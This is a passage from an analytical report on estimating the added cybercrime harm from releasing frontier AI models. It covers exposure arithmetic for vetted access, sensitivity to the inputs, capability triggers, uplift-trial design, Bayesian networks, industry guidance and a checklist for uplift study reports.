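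Anterola and colleagues set a limit of $1 billion a year. To stay below it, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public release (1 ÷ 67.9), or about 3% if the model added half as much harm. A developer could reach 1.5% in several ways, because exposure depends on how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how many requests they can make and how often they escape detection. As an invented example, suppose 10% of attackers get access and keep 80% of the model's ability, limits on use halve the number of attacks, and monitoring misses 30% of them. Exposure is then 1.2% (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3). Leaks, such as theft of the model, could add another 0.2 percentage points.

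An auditor could check each of these numbers. This is the method's main strength, because it makes "vetted access" a measurable claim about how many criminals a company keeps out.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The next table shows the result recalculated with different assumptions. All the figures come from the paper's inputs, but the last two rows change the paper's comparison.

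| Assumption | Added harm at public release | Access that keeps harm below $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Half the added harm | $34 billion | 3% |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |
| Success rate on the range is 26%, the low end of its interval | $57.8 billion | 1.7% |
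| Success rate on the range is 88%, the high end | $76.2 billion | 1.3% |
| Existing attackers also use the model | $164 billion | 0.6% |
| Comparison with GPT-5.5 instead of no AI | $12 billion | 8.3% |

The original calculation counts only extra attempts. It assumes that existing attackers gain nothing from the model, although the paper's general formula can include such gains. If existing attackers outside the elite group had the same success rates as the newcomers, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

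The last row matters most for a release decision. By the same method, public access to GPT-5.5 adds $55.9 billion. If attackers could already use GPT-5.5, releasing Mythos Preview would add only the remaining $12 billion. That is still far above the limit, but the developer could allow more than five times as much access.

### What is wrong with the inputs

The access figures are less precise than they look because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves. They picked the numbers for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would be $500 billion, and they have no source for the exposure factors. The harm from vetted access would exceed $1 billion if real exposure were a little over three times what they assume. They acknowledge all this and describe the results as illustrations.

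The success rates are also doubtful, because the paper assumes that real attacks succeed 60% of the time, a rate taken from a cyber range without defenders. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply estimated probabilities for each stage of an attack, they get 8.4%, and they don't resolve the conflict between the two figures.

The lower rate would only reduce the total to about $52 billion. Even a model that never finished the range would add $49.9 billion by this method, because the assumptions about phishing, simple malware and other common crimes do not depend on the range. The range therefore cannot test most of the harm it is meant to help measure.

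The calculation leaves out defence, although defenders may also gain most from AI against those common crimes. Anterola and colleagues show that the total would fall to $43.1 billion if better defence cancelled half of the added harm from common crimes, and to $18.25 billion if it cancelled all of that harm. In both cases, the harm from public access would still exceed the limit unless defenders also used AI to stop attacks on large companies.

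The problem with the $1 billion limit is that it comes from SB 53, which applies it to property damage from a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues apply it to a whole year's harm. They say it is only a rough reference point. A hundred thousand phishing losses of $10,000 each in one year would reach $1 billion, but none would be a catastrophe under the law.

In the paper's figures, only attacks on critical infrastructure and attacks on a whole country cost more than $1 billion each on average. The model adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of these kinds a year, or roughly one every 380 years. Averages hide extreme cases, so this result makes public release look too safe by the law's standard. The Binance theft, for example, cost about $6.3 billion, over a thousand times the average loss assumed for an attack on a large company. A regulator needs to decide whether to prevent rare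 disasters or a large increase in ordinary crime, since each calls for a different limit.

### A trigger that one success can set off

Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that does not depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to add safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate on AISI's 32-step range was above zero. It would have to set the number of attempts, the token budget and the supporting software in advance.

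With this type of confidence interval, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25%. Requiring the lower end to be above zero is therefore no stricter than requiring one success.

The result also depends on how many attempts the tester makes. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of setting off the trigger in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A company could reduce its risk of extra duties by agreeing to a test with few attempts. Requiring the lower end of the estimated range to exceed 5% would take three successes in ten. Anterola and colleagues avoid such a number because someone would have to defend it, whereas the first completed attack marks a visible change in what models can do.

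That change has already happened. Even the open-weight Kimi K3, which completed the range in one of ten attempts, would meet the trigger. The trigger could still serve as a minimum standard for safeguards, but it doesn't show whether a new model adds risk. Anterola and colleagues also propose higher levels, which are more relevant now, for finding flaws without help and for breaking into well-defended networks.

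### Where a trial result enters the formula

An uplift trial can give a better estimate of the success rate than the range score, but it cannot measure the number of attempts or the loss per success.

Suppose 600 moderately skilled people take part in a trial. In the group with the best public model, 20% complete an attack like those on small firms, compared with 30% in the group with the new model. The gain is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17.

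Anterola and colleagues assume 500,000 ransomware attempts against small firms each year, at $550,000 per success. If attackers used the new model in 10% of those attempts, the added harm would be $2.75 billion (50,000 attempts × 0.10 added successes per attempt × $550,000). Applying the confidence interval to the same calculation gives a range of about $0.9 billion to $4.6 billion. To stay below $1 billion, the developer would not need to limit access at the low end of that range, but would have to reduce it to about 22% of the unrestricted level at the high end.

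A trial as small as RAND's could not show whether the model raised or lowered harm. With 39 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 29, or from $2.5 billion less harm to $8 billion more.

A larger trial cannot remove the other uncertainties. If the share of attempts that use the new model might be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the estimate of added harm varies fiftyfold, compared with about fivefold from the uncertainty in the 600-person trial. Researchers can combine such ranges by having a computer draw a plausible value for each input, calculate the added harm, and repeat this thousands of times. Murray and colleagues recommend this method, but Anterola and colleagues have not yet applied it.

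A regulator must also decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the law restricts any model that raises success by more than 5 points. If the regulator has to prove that the gain is above 5, the invented trial would not justify a restriction, because the gain might be only 3. The same trial would justify one if the developer had to prove that the gain is below 5, because it might be as high as 17. People who want to restrict early and people who want to wait for evidence could therefore accept the same data and still disagree. A developer with the burden of proof would also need a large trial. Even if both groups succeeded 20% of the time, each group would need about 490 people to bring the upper end of the interval below 5 points.

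### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, suggest using a Bayesian network to combine trial results with other evidence. The network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, such as whether a model writes persuasive messages, whether criminals adopt it and whether victims respond. Arrows show which quantities influence others, and each quantity has a set of probabilities that depend on the quantities influencing it. When new evidence changes one probability, software updates the rest.

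An invented example with one uncertain quantity shows the arithmetic. Before any trial, experts think there is a 30% chance that a model gives attackers large uplift. The model will add $5 billion of harm a year if it does, and $0.1 billion if it doesn't. If uplift is large, a large trial has an 80% chance of detecting it and a small trial has a 23% chance. If uplift isn't large, each trial has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

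| Evidence | Chance of large uplift | Expected added harm |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | 30% | $1.6 billion |
| Small trial finds no uplift | 26% | $1.4 billion |
| Large trial finds no uplift | 8% | $0.5 billion |
| Small trial finds uplift | 66% | $3.4 billion |
| Large trial finds uplift | 87% | $4.4 billion |

With a limit of $1 billion, only the large trial could clear the model for release, because the small trial's failure to find uplift barely changes the estimate. A rule that treated any finding of "no significant effect" as a pass would therefore reward companies for running weak studies.

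Jackson and colleagues apply their approach to phishing, the largest single source of added harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate. They do not propose a final threshold, but they want thresholds expressed in numbers, with the uncertainty stated. They object that most existing thresholds rely on capability tests or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence from real attacks. A Bayesian network can include such evidence and be updated as it arrives, and it is more suitable than a single multiplication when several inputs affect one another. But it still needs a probability for every link. If nobody has data on how many criminals adopt new models, experts must guess, as they would with the simpler formula.

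### The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

The industry's own guidance leaves much more to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that the Forum's members mostly watch for large uplift to people with little hacking skill and for models that can carry out whole attacks without human help. It favours capability thresholds because capabilities track risk better than compute does and are easier to measure than risk itself.

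The Forum suggests a mixed approach in which evaluators first use compute to select models, then compare each one with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have changed materially. If the compute threshold were 10²⁶ operations, though, most of the Claude models of 2026 would not be selected.

The Forum says no single test can determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends looking at several tasks that hold attackers back, including planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malware and gaining greater control inside a network, and asking whether the model does significantly better on each than other available resources. This is a question about uplift, and it helps researchers choose tasks for a trial.

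But companies have not agreed on what "significant" means or how much evidence is enough, so two of them could get identical results and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the guidance. Most of their thresholds also concern unskilled attackers, although the Frontier Model Forum recognises that skilled, well-funded groups may be able to do the most harm. Part of the guidance was also soon out of date, because it came out on 13 February and listed a cyber threshold that Anthropic dropped 11 days later.

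The approaches could work together. A company's size or research spending could determine whether it has to test, which would avoid the gap that Kaplan described. A regulator could use the Forum's list of difficult tasks to decide which models need an uplift trial, then use the trial's success rates to estimate added harm. The regulator should treat the final dollar figure as a range and publish the guesses behind it.

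### What an uplift study must report

For a study to support a threshold, its report should include:

1. **The decision rule.** What gain would justify a restriction, who has to prove it, and whether the researchers fixed both before they saw the results.
2. **The model.** The exact version, its safeguards, the tools and token budget, and whether anything changed during the study.
3. **The participants.** Their minimum and maximum skill, and their experience with AI. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, required participants in their biology study to have taken a relevant college course but excluded anyone with a degree in the field.
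4. **The comparison.** Whether the other group had the best public model, the internet alone or something else, and how many people broke the rules.
5. **The task.** Which parts of an attack people attempted, what defences they faced, and which real attacks the task resembles.
6. **The groups.** How the researchers assigned people, how many were in each group and how many dropped out.
7. **The success rates.** The rate in each group and the difference between them, with a confidence interval.
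8. **The power.** The smallest gain that the study had a good chance of detecting.
9. **Partial progress.** How far people got, how long they took and what each success cost, since these could affect how many attacks criminals attempt.
10. **The missing inputs.** A source and a range for the number of attempts, the share of attackers who would use the model and the loss per success, with guesses labelled as guesses.
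11. **The added harm.** A range for each planned form of release, compared both with no AI and with the best public model.
12. **Independence.** Who paid for the study, who chose the tasks and whether the developer could block publication.
13. **An expiry date.** When the testing took place, and which changes to the model or its rivals would require a new study.
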